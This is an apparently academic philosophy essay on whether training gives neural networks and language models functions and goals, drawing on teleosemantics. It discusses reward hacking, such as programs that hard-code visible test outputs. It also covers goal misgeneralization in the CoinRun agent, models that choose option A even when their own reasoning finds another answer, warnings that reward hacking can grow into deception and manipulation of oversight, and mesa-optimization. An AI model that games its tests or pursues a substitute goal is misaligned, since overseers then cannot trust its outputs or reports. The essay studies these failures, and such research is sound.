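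Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection. Weights far from their best values tend to have large gradients and change quickly, while weights close to their best values change slowly and so persist. He compares training to selective breeding to answer the objection that gradients bias the variation. But a breeder chooses among animals that already exist, which is more like testing a weight at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 and keeping the best value than like calculating a slope.

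Arthur defines an adaptation as a value that makes a state more persistent, and this also seems to include some faults. In many networks, a unit outputs zero unless its total input is positive. A bad update can lower that total so far that it is never positive for any training example. The unit then always outputs zero, its gradients are all zero, and training cannot make it active again. The setting that caused the fault therefore persists, like Boorse's leaking hose, which prevented its own repair. Persistence therefore cannot be enough, so Butlin requires that a feature's effects help to bring about the right kind of feedback.

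Shea's account of learning from feedback handles the silent unit better, because no feedback has reinforced what the unit does. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* treats the training of language models as the natural place to look for a stabilising process of Shea's kind. In the toy cases, the disposition to go left meets Shea's conditions as soon as reward has strengthened it, if the system reaches the outcome robustly. The weight that jumps from 0.5 to 1 is a less clear case. The network's right answer has no past consequences at first, so its consequences can explain why the network still gives it only after later feedback.

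Millikan can assign a function to something that has not yet been tried, as she does to a chameleon's new colour pattern. Engineers copy training algorithms from one project to the next because the algorithms reduce error. A weight that such an algorithm sets could therefore have the derived function of reducing error, even if nobody has tried it. Butlin similarly says that real forms of learning have functions themselves, from natural selection or design, and that this should make us more confident that their products are subject to standards.

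Garson's theory requires competition, so it gives different results for a single weight and for the choice between left and right. A single weight doesn't compete with anything, and its growth is like the strengthening of a single synapse under Hebb's rule, which Garson says creates no new function. Left and right compete because their probabilities must add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. This fixed total may be a better example of a shared resource than the infant's time.

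Parts of a single network can also compete. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) claims that in a network with more weights than it needs, gradient descent amplifies useful patterns of weights and diminishes others, much as selection does in a population. Plain gradient descent does not necessarily diminish any of them, but engineers often combine it with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

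Suppose two routes carry a signal to the same output, which should be 1. Each route has two equal weights in a row and contributes their product times the signal it receives. The strong route receives a signal of 1 and the weak route 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 1%, each step multiplies a route's weights by

1 + 0.1 × error × signal − 0.01

On its own, the weak route grows until the error falls to 0.2, where growth and decay balance and the route supplies 0.8 of the output. If the strong route is also present, it reduces the error to 0.1. The weak route then gains 0.5% per step but loses 1%, so it dies out. Similarly, the synapses from a kitten's covered eye lose out only when they compete with active synapses. On Garson's theory, the strong route could then have the function of carrying the signal, if we accept that the remaining error is a shared resource. One route can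 at least use it up at the other's expense.

### Which parts acquire functions

Suppose the one-weight network had a second input that was zero in every training example. The gradient for that input's weight is the error times the input, so the gradient would always be zero. If the weight started at 0.37, it would still be 0.37 at the end of training. It would survive without ever affecting the network's output, as a neutral trait may survive in a population. Arthur's definition correctly excludes it, because its value makes no difference to how long it persists.

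If the input becomes 1 once the system is in use, the weight will add 0.37 to the output. This may help or do harm, but on a selected-effect theory the weight is neither performing a function nor malfunctioning. So a part of a trained network doesn't necessarily have a function. With a weight decay of 1% per step, the unused weight would shrink to about 0.14 after 100 steps. Weight decay thus erodes useless weights as mutation erodes useless eyes, and the rate of shrinkage roughly indicates how long a part could last without contributing.

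Even a weight that training has changed may have no separate function. Suppose two inputs are always equal to 1, and their weights start at 0.5 and 0. Training changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so they end at 0.75 and 0.25. Training made them add up to 1, but the split depends on their starting values. The pair plausibly has the function of producing the right total, but the smaller weight does not have the function of producing a quarter of it.

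This is a reason to look for functions in larger components, and researchers can now trace some of these components to the data that shaped them. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) studied induction heads, components of language models that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B the next time A appears. They used gradients to estimate how much each training text contributed to this ability in a head, then retrained small models with some of the texts removed or repeated.

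Removing highly influential texts, up to 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads' development, and repeating those texts sped it up. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had little effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as computer markup. Continuing a pattern reduces error most where patterns recur, so these results support the selected-effect explanation that the heads are there because copying patterns helped the model predict.

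However, the heads did not depend on a few special texts. Models with the influential texts removed and models with them repeated eventually reached similar scores, and the heads still developed to some extent when the experimenters blocked learning from a random 95% of the texts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training data as a whole produces the heads, while the influential texts mainly affect how quickly they form. Selection explains a frog's snapping in a similar way, through the many flies its ancestors caught rather than any particular one.

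Which component does a job may also change during training. Wang disabled parts of small language models before and after individual updates to see which part contributed most to a given answer. The main contributor changed in 228 of roughly 1,650 comparisons, and some parts could take over when others were disabled. If this holds more widely, a component's function may depend on when in training we look. On Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory, a finished network's functions would depend on the last stretch of training, so a part that did a job early on could have lost that function by the end.

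## What training selects a language model for

Developers train language models in stages, and the feedback changes from one stage to the next, so it matters which part of training counts as recent. In pre-training, the first stage, the model is given part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text.

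This feedback favours matching what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose a sentence about Australia's capital recurs in the training texts, ending with "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of q and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss is

−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when q, the probability the model assigns to the true answer, is 0.6. If the model assigned the true answer a probability of 99%, its average loss would be about 1.85, and gradient descent would push it back towards repeating the mistake 40% of the time.

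Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material. In instruction tuning, they show it requests paired with good responses, and training favours outputs that resemble those responses. In preference tuning, raters compare two responses to the same request. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a second network to predict the raters' choices and uses its scores as the reward for the language model. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model directly so that preferred responses become more likely and rejected ones less likely. Both methods favour the kind of response raters choose and discourage the model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

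Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program checks the model's answer to a maths problem against an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests. The training favours passing the check. If only the final answer counts, a muddled derivation that happens to end in the right number gets the same reward as a sound one.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training meets the teleosemantic requirement of selection. If it does, "helping to lower the loss" is still too general a description of what a configuration of weights is for, just as "contributing to fitness" is too general a description of what the heart is for. Every useful part does this, so the description doesn't distinguish one part's function from another's. A more specific answer has to say how a part lowers the loss, and in particular whether it tracks the world or only words. Goldstein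 and Levinstein grant that there is "no direct pressure" on a model to represent the world or the truth, but they think it may come to represent the world because this helps it predict text.

### From text to the world

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some training does give a model's states functions concerned with the world. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

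1. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired, through selection, the function of carrying it.
2. A language model's states carry information about the world.
3. Training is a form of selection, so a state can acquire the function of carrying the information that made it useful.
4. Some of the feedback in training depends on how the world is.
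5. Therefore, some of the model's states have the function of carrying information about the world, and they misrepresent it when they get it wrong.

The first step requires a function because information alone does not explain error. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for things on her right, even though her visual system carries as much information about their positions as anyone else's. To say that her visual system misrepresents those positions, we need a standard of correctness, which the amount of information does not supply.

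The second step may seem doubtful, since a model trained only on text has been exposed to nothing else. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people who live in the world wrote the text, and that people also learn a great deal from text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still talk about it.

For the fourth step, they distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at this depends only on text. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing a state of affairs accurately. In their main example, developers apply DPO to a model using judges who rank responses solely by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Training then strengthens internal states because they help the model give true answers. If the model later gives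 a false answer, it fails by a standard that comes from its own training, whatever its readers think. The model can have this function without being especially accurate, just as sperm have the function of fertilising an egg even though most never do.

Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, since pre-training had already made models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states mean anything are separate questions. This seems right on a selected-effect theory, under which a crude organ can have a function and Swampman's brain has none. A brief stage of training could therefore introduce a new function if it selected for the relevant effect.

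Goldstein and Levinstein also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training may sometimes be enough. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They report that researchers trained classifiers to read the contents of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the classifiers were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In a later experiment, researchers altered the activity so that it encoded one player's piece as the other's, and the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

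The experiment is good evidence that the model uses a record of the board. It is weaker evidence that the model tracks the world outside the text, because the moves in a game of Othello completely determine the position. A state that tracks the board therefore also tracks a fact about the list of moves. The training texts do not determine Australia's capital in this way, and they could get it wrong. Grindrod agrees with Butlin that pre-training alone gives a model no function concerned with the world, and raises the case of a sophisticated artificial language with no interpretation. A model could presumably learn to predict that language too, although its tokens would not be about anything.

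The 2023 version of the argument relied mainly on RLHF, with some support from models' ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt. The 2025 revision set out the case for pre-training at length, and the version published in February 2026 still requires both information and a history of selection. In a blog post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière still call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one. They add that a model's states might represent features of the world that do not match any human concept.

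### Whether the argument assumes what it should explain

A more general objection is that selection can give a state content only in a system that already uses content. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how something that represents nothing first comes to represent anything. Wu argues that teleosemantics and several rival theories rely, at some step, on concepts that apply only to systems already organised to represent. Fred Dretske, for example, thought that during a period of learning a state comes to represent what it indicates. Wu objects that the learning presupposes an architecture in which the state can take on that role.

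The architecture need not represent anything at the start of training. Suppose that in a network with random weights, one unit happens to be slightly more active when a text is about the past. Later layers receive this unit's activity and do something arbitrary with it. If a stronger connection from the unit to those layers would help the network predict past-tense verbs, gradient descent will strengthen it. Before that, the unit's activity was only correlated with texts about the past and able to affect the output. Likewise, the pumping of the first hearts was only a useful effect before it became a function.

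Wu could reply that this explains only what the paper calls statistical encoding, which learning can produce in a system that represents nothing. The richer representation Wu has in mind requires the system's own organisation to register a mistake as a failure. A frog that swallows a lead pellet may never register a mistake, and the same may be true of a language model whose weights no longer change. Wu's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that training produces this richer representation than against the claim that training gives a model's states functions.

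### Preferred answers and true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe judges who rank responses by how true they are. Real raters can only choose the response that seems true to them, and they may also like a response for its length, tone or confidence.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. In 70 pairs, they know the subject or can look it up, and they choose the true answer. The other 30 pairs are about obscure subjects, so the raters choose whichever answer sounds more confident, which is the false one in 20 pairs. A model that always gave the true answer would win 80 of the 100 comparisons, while a model that always gave the answer raters believed would win all 100. On the obscure subjects, the feedback favours false answers, which win 20 times out of 30.

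When raters check answers against a reliable source, training can select for both truth and persuasiveness, because an answer's being true helps to bring about the raters' verdict. It might seem that there is selection only for convincing the raters, with truth as a by-product like the noise of the heart, since training would change the model in the same way if the answer's truth changed but the verdict did not. By similar reasoning, though, there was no selection for pumping blood, since an animal whose tissues received the same oxygen by some other means would be equally fit whether or not its heart pumped. There was selection for pumping because pumping is how the oxygen reached the tissues.

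On the obscure subjects, whether an answer is true makes no difference to what the raters choose, so their choices don't select for truth, however much they care about it. Fodor might disagree, since he held that Granny selects her zinnias for price because she cares about price. By that standard, raters who want true answers select for truth even when they choose false ones. But that standard relies on the raters' intentions rather than on what their choices strengthened in the model.

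Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to the areas where preference tuning has emphasised accuracy. The example suggests narrowing this to areas where raters could also tell which answers were accurate. RLHF complicates this further because the reward for most responses comes from the network that predicts raters' choices. If that network has learned to give high scores to long answers with many references, training will favour such answers even when a rater who read one would reject it.

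On checkable tasks, a model does not need to persuade anyone. If the key to an arithmetic problem is right, an answer passes only if it is correct. This feedback depends on the correct answer more reliably than a rater's impression does, but it is available only for questions that have a key.

### Functions without goals

Even if training gives a model's states functions concerned with the world, the model may not have goals. Butlin denies that models with only pre-training are agents, because their outputs during pre-training don't affect their later inputs. The next passage comes from the training texts whatever the model predicted.

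Butlin thinks people overlook this because of how they use the models. To write a paragraph, a model produces one token, receives the lengthened text as its new input, and produces another. It would be useful for the model to choose a word because of what it could then write later. But Butlin argues that a model can do this only if its outputs affected its later inputs in training and it has some way to evaluate whole sequences. Looking ahead is not enough, because some translation systems compare several complete sentences before committing to one, but only to find the most probable sentence, not to influence their later inputs.

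Reinforcement learning on whole responses seems to meet both conditions. Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, and the reward depends on the finished response. So a model can learn to begin with a definition because definitions lead to clearer explanations. But if we count the whole response as one action, and the next request does not depend on it, the model faces only a bandit problem, which Butlin considers insufficient for agency. His instrumental view does not determine which way to count. The case is clearer when a model learns over many steps to run code, read the error message and try again, because its actions change what it encounters next.

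In its basic form, however, DPO trains a model on a fixed collection of responses that raters have already compared, so nothing the model produces during this training affects the data it receives. On Butlin's view, DPO would therefore not give a model goals. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière use DPO for their clearest example of training that creates a function concerned with the world. Someone could accept both views and conclude that such a model's states have the function of tracking the truth, although the model does not have the goal of telling the truth.

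### What developers intend and what the reward favours

People choose the texts, raters and tests used in training, so any functions that training creates may derive from human purposes, as a hammer's function does, without depending on how an observer interprets the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly think that a model's states can have meaning independently of our interpretations, even though that meaning came from us.

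In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller, since people tune both and judge whether they succeed. A selected-effect theorist can accept the comparison. If an engineer tries several settings and keeps one because it holds a tank at a steady temperature, that setting has a function too. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that having such functions amounts to understanding anything.

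When people's reward does not match their intentions, the function they have given a model is harder to identify. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* describes three kinds of mismatch. A reward may give the right considerations the wrong weights, measure a different property in place of the intended one, or measure the right property over too narrow a range, such as by testing a program on only a handful of inputs.

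Suppose developers want a model to write programs that solve a hard problem in general, but they give a reward of 1 to any program that passes five tests, which the model can read. In 100 attempts, the model tries a general method 90 times, and 9 of those programs pass. The other 10 times, it writes a program that recognises the five test inputs and prints the expected outputs, and all 10 pass. The average reward is 0.1 for a general method and 1 for a lookup program, so training tends to make lookup programs more common.

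On an intention-based account of artefacts, a thing's function is whatever its makers meant it to do. The model's makers meant it to solve the problem, so it malfunctions when it writes a lookup program. On a history-based account, the model's function is what the feedback strengthened, which was passing the tests, and the lookup program passes them.

The intention-based account explains why a prototype that has never worked can still be a failed aeroplane, and it gives customers a reason to call the lookup program defective. But the developers' intention does not explain why the model writes such programs. If the maker of Sober's sorting toy had wanted it to collect green balls, the toy would still have selected balls for being small, because the size of the holes determined which balls got through. The tests play the same role in training as the holes do in the toy.

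However, developers' intentions can also enter the history. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the many choices involved in designing an AI system could count as selection, as they could for other artefacts. Suppose a company trains ten models, inspects the programs they write, and releases the only one that rarely writes lookup programs. The model's ability to solve problems in general then helps to explain why it is in use and the other nine are not, while passing tests explains much of why its weights are as they are. Selection can act both during a model's training and between trained models, as it can on genes and groups, and it can favour different behaviour at each level. If the company never notices the lookup programs, there is no selection against them at either level, and its intentions explain only why it chose those tests.

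### Whether later training replaces earlier functions

A trained model's dispositions come from several stages of training, and the modern-history theory gives priority to whatever recently maintained them. Suppose that in pre-training a model develops a state that tracks how angry a writer is, because angry messages tend to receive angry replies. Raters later favor calm replies to angry customers. If fine-tuning keeps the state because it now helps the model choose a calm reply, the state's use has changed, as happened with the penguin's flipper.

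The state may still track anger, although its contribution to the output has changed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that a representation's function depends on both what caused it and the later parts of the system that use it. On that view, fine-tuning could change the state's function without changing what activates it.

Other functions may continue. Raters prefer grammatical answers, so whatever made the model's sentences grammatical in pre-training still does something the feedback favours. Later training can also add new functions to old ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe robots controlled by models trained first on text and images and then on physical tasks. They think the later training adds standards of success in handling objects to whatever functions the model already had.

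The difficult cases are dispositions that fine-tuning neither uses nor removes. If weight decay shrinks an unused weight by one part in a million at each step of fine-tuning, the weight loses only about 1% of its value over 10,000 steps. Griffiths proposed that a trait keeps its function until the point when it would have begun to degenerate if it were useless. On that view, fine-tuning may be too short to cancel the functions that pre-training created.

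The penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour preserves a disposition because the earlier model had it, whether or not the disposition does anything useful. Since the disposition's effects play no part in why the penalty preserves it, the penalty gives it no new function. Any function the disposition has must come from the earlier stage.

Suppose well-informed raters reject "Sydney", the answer the model gives 40% of the time, and fine-tuning makes it rare without eliminating it. When the model still says "Sydney", it fails by the standard that the raters' feedback introduced. Now suppose it repeats a common misconception about a subject that no feedback covered. Pre-training favoured that answer because people often write it, and nothing since has favoured another. The answer is false, but it is not a failure by any standard in the model's history unless fine-tuning on other subjects gave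 the model's states a general function of tracking the truth.

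## When a trained system pursues something other than what was rewarded

Even if fine-tuning has made it a failure for a model to say "Sydney", the model may go on saying it. Selected-effect theories are about what a system is supposed to do, by the standard of its history, which can differ from what it will try to do. What a heart does rarely differs from what it is supposed to do unless something is wrong with the heart or the body around it. But a system that acts towards a goal can be in good working order and still skilfully pursue the wrong goal. An engineer who wants to prevent an accident needs to know what the system will do, so it matters whether we can infer that from what it is supposed to do.

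### Sugar and contraception

Evolution provides the best-known cases of organisms pursuing something other than what was selected for. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, describes taste buds that led our ancestors to sugar and fat when these were scarce. People today have the same taste buds, but chocolate is cheap, and eating too much of it can leave someone with fewer descendants. Anyone whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving. The essay's title comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who wrote that organisms are best thought of as executing adaptations, not as maximising fitness. An organism acts on dispositions that worked for its ancestors, whether or not they still work.

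If taste aimed at fitness, it should change when the diet does. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that people with too many calories and too few micronutrients would then start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Contraception is a clearer case. People use it because they know it prevents reproduction, so their behaviour does not come from a mistake about how to have more children.

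None of this counts against a selected-effect theory of function. The taste for sugar can have the function of bringing in calories even when the calories do harm. But Yudkowsky also observes that the atoms of a screwdriver carry no label of its purpose, and that a toaster will not reshape itself to fit a whole loaf. Selected-effect theorists agree that a function is not a label inside the thing, since they think it depends on the thing's history. That history can affect what the thing does next only through the traits it has left there, which may include a liking for sugar but no concern for descendants.

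### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a similar gap in an artificial agent. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, gets past monsters and obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 for touching the coin. Obstacles varied from level to level, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dealt competently with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

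An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the experimenters worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin somewhat less often. In a later repetition, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a baseline agent got the moved coin in 55.50% of levels, and an agent trained on 100,000 levels did only 3.63 percentage points better. Even that advantage could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

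Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from incompetence by asking whether a system's behaviour is better explained as that of an agent acting to obtain some reward or that of a device following a policy without any objective. They tried this comparison on simple routes through a small grid. A policy that walked to the goal's old position after the goal had moved had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, as did a policy that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that got stuck when its starting point changed had a probability of about 7%.

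When only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Suppose an agent that always runs to the end touches a moved coin by accident half the time. In 100 training levels, two of them with moved coins, it would get 99 coins, while an agent that went for the coin would get 100. On these figures, a 1% difference in reward was enough to change what the agent learned to pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level also helped. An agent trained on those levels went on to find coins anywhere.

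More varied training does not always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The experimenters then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, so going to the corner no longer always succeeded. The agents still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

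The coin experiment is still a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to distinguish misgeneralisation from a badly chosen objective. The lookup programs that pass a coding test result from a badly chosen objective, because the test rewards the wrong programs. In CoinRun, the reward was correct in every level.

### Models that always choose A

A language model can learn a shortcut even when the reward is correct in every example. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 maths problems, each rewritten as a question with four options. In one version of the training, the right answer was always option A, while in a control version its position varied. The reward depended on the format of the response and the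 final choice, but not on the reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answers in random positions.

After the control training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights answered about 67% of questions correctly and chose A about a third of the time. After the biased training, it chose A 99% of the time and answered about 26% correctly, roughly the same as guessing. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept their accuracy under the same biased training and did not adopt the shortcut of choosing A.

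Some models worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. A second language model, used to judge the reasoning of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, found this in about 66% of responses after biased training and 6% after control training. A mechanical check that compared the final number in the reasoning with the right answer found it in only 19% after biased training. The estimates differ a lot, but both methods found an increase.

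The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in biology, logic and other fields, the smaller Qwen model chose A 77% of the time after biased training, compared with 27% after control training. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between a harmful option and honest work. It chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when that option was A, and never when it was B. Although this was a single question, swapping the options ruled out a preference for harm as the explanation.

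They then trained the models for another 200 steps with the answers shuffled. This removed the shortcut from some models but not others. Two runs of the smaller Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the questions in other subjects.

Models can also learn shortcuts from a flawed reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that such shortcuts can grow into deception and attempts to manipulate oversight. Results in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) are more mixed. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to exploit its reward showed more deception involving tools as training went on, while a comparison model showed less. A version of GPT-4o that learned to exploit its reward scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment, as did its comparison model, although an internal feature associated with a toxic persona had become more active.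 So a shortcut can spread to some new situations without producing generally bad behaviour.

### Did the agent fail?

Suppose the CoinRun agent runs past a moved coin and reaches the end of the level. Whether it has failed depends on which version of the selected-effect theory we use.

On Sober's distinction, training selected for touching the coin, and running to the end helped only as a way to reach it. Reaching the end of a training level would have earned nothing if the experimenters had removed the coin, and touching the coin would still have earned 10 if they had moved it. Millikan's theory supports the same conclusion, because the disposition to run right benefited earlier versions of the agent only when there was a coin at the end. If an agent's goal is the kind of outcome that reinforced its behaviour, this agent's goal is to get the coin, and it malfunctions when it runs past the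 coin. An account based on the developers' intentions also implies that the goal is to get the coin, because that is what they intended the agent to do.

Papineau's account supports the opposite verdict, because it holds that a desire is for its most immediate effect. If a state inside the agent makes it run right, the state's most immediate effect is to get the agent to the end. Touching the coin is a further result, just as having children is a further result of a desire for sex. The agent would then have the goal of reaching the end and would have achieved it.

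Neander's theory also supports this verdict if the agent never learned to respond to the coin. The agent has two parts: an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference to them. Training cannot have selected for sensitivity to the coin in a part that never had it. However, this evidence is about the critic, and only the agent's behaviour suggests that the actor was also insensitive to the coin.

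One could also say that the history leaves the question open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. Getting the coin and reaching the end meet this condition, at least roughly, when the coin is always at the end. The history therefore fits both goals equally well under a version of the theory based only on which behaviour succeeded. Sober's test can still separate them because it also depends on what would have earned the reward in other circumstances. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels would remove the ambiguity, since running to the end would no longer always succeed.

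The dispute resembles the one about whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake, but the stakes are easier to see with the models that choose A. By Sober's test, training clearly selected for correct answers, since a correct answer in position C would have earned the reward for correctness and a wrong answer in position A would not. Yet predictions of the smaller Qwen model's next answer based on this result would usually have been wrong, because the test identifies what the model was supposed to do rather than what it had learned to do.

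### What reward strengthens

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) explains why a learner need not pursue its reward. In one example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, and those were about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reward, but this gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a disposition to seek reward.

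What Turner calls a "reward optimizer" would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A common argument for expecting such agents is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness without producing organisms that try to maximise it. He adds that if an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is equally selection for reaching red objects. Sober would call this selection *of* a disposition to reach red objects, rather than *for* it, but this correction does not weaken Turner's argument. A learner may still end up pursuing something that training selected only because it accompanied what earned the reward.

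A trained system may also keep pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where it needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When they changed the mazes to have twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. This fits Papineau's remark that reinforcement can give an animal a new desire for the means.

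Turner concedes that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and that he had not analysed systems that begin as pre-trained language models. Pre-training texts describe rewards and machines that seek them, so a language model may begin reinforcement learning with reward-directed reasoning that training could then strengthen.

An online reply to Turner, *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics*, accepts that agents do not usually pursue reward as such, but argues that reward does more than shape their dispositions. An agent that is still learning has to weigh what it already knows how to get against the chance of finding something better. According to the reply, we need to treat reward as a measure of success to explain how the agent does this. This argument applies only to agents that are still learning, so it gives no reason to say that the CoinRun agent was pursuing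 reward in the test, when its weights were no longer changing.

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish the objective of training from an objective that the trained system may have. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on its objective. The trained network may also be an optimiser, if it searches through possible plans for one that does well on its own objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the problem of matching its objective to the training objective "inner alignment". They also warn that a system is not an optimiser merely because its behaviour maximises something.

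The warning applies to CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without a learned optimiser and that their experiments do not demonstrate one. The agent may compare plans for reaching the right-hand side, or it may just be disposed to run right and jump over obstacles. So on accounts that require a separate state like a desire, it is unclear whether the agent has a goal, even though it behaves as if it does.

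### Functions for the states inside

A selected-effect theorist can accept Turner's argument and still hold that history determines the agent's goal. The best way to do this is to assign functions to the agent's internal states as well as to its behaviour as a whole. Evolution selected for reproduction partly by giving people a desire for sugar, and on teleosemantic accounts that desire has its own function, which is to get sugar. Similarly, training may have given the CoinRun agent a state that makes it move right. Rewards strengthened this state because moving right led to the coin, so its function is to move the agent right. The agent's goal is whatever this state has the function of bringing about, so what the agent is supposed to do is also what it will do.

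This reply avoids the mistake of assuming that whatever earned the reward must be the goal, and it allows one system to have several goals, as the experiments seem to require. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and each time passed through it and kept moving right, although the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. So even "reaching the end" didn't quite describe what the agent was doing. The Qwen model that reasoned its way to the right answer and then chose A shows a similar division.

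However, the theorist has to know which internal states training produced. Before the wall experiment, a complete record of the levels and rewards would have been equally consistent with a state for moving right, a state for reaching the wall or a state for getting the coin. Each would have led the agent to the coin in training, so rewards would have strengthened it. The experimenters chose between the first two by watching what the agent did. If it had stopped at the wall, the theorist would have credited it with a wall-seeking state and given that state a function in the same way, so the theory, used this way, redescribes the result without predicting it.

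A researcher might avoid this problem by finding the relevant state inside the network before the test. That would allow a real prediction, but the prediction would come from what the state does now. The state's history would add a standard by which it could fail, and someone interested only in prediction might not look for that history. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals, and notes that a trained agent may not adopt its reward function as its goal. By this definition, "it is trying to go right" is a good description of the CoinRun agent whatever happened in training.

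### Predicting goals from training

Training history can still help to predict an agent's goals. The CoinRun experiments support the prediction that an agent is less likely to adopt a substitute goal if that goal sometimes fails in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then gave some agents a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards, they tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

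The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to score each object, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would usually choose in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. After the second stage, agents often still valued what they had learned to value in the first.

These scores came from watching each agent, but Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from training alone. It gives every colour and shape a value, and training raises the total value of the rewarded object. How much each feature gains depends on its salience, which is how readily the network learns to value it. In a simplified version, where all values start at zero and features do not affect one another,

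value of a feature = T × s² / (sum of s² over the object's features)

Here T is the object's total value after training and s is a feature's salience. Suppose an agent has learned to reach a red cross, T is 5, and the salience is 2 for shape and 1 for colour. The cross shape is worth 5 × 4/5 = 4, and red is worth 1. If the agent has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, the odds that it chooses the cross are e^(4 − 1), or about 20 to 1. If shape and colour were equally salient, each would be worth 2.5 and the agent would have no preference. If colour were more salient, the agent would prefer the red ring. The training objects and the rule for rewarding them are the same in all three cases.

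Brown and Young fitted the full model to 298 agents, using the same 57 parameters for all of them. It predicted preferences better than a version that considered only the last stage of training. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. An agent's training history can therefore predict its goals as well as redescribe them afterwards.

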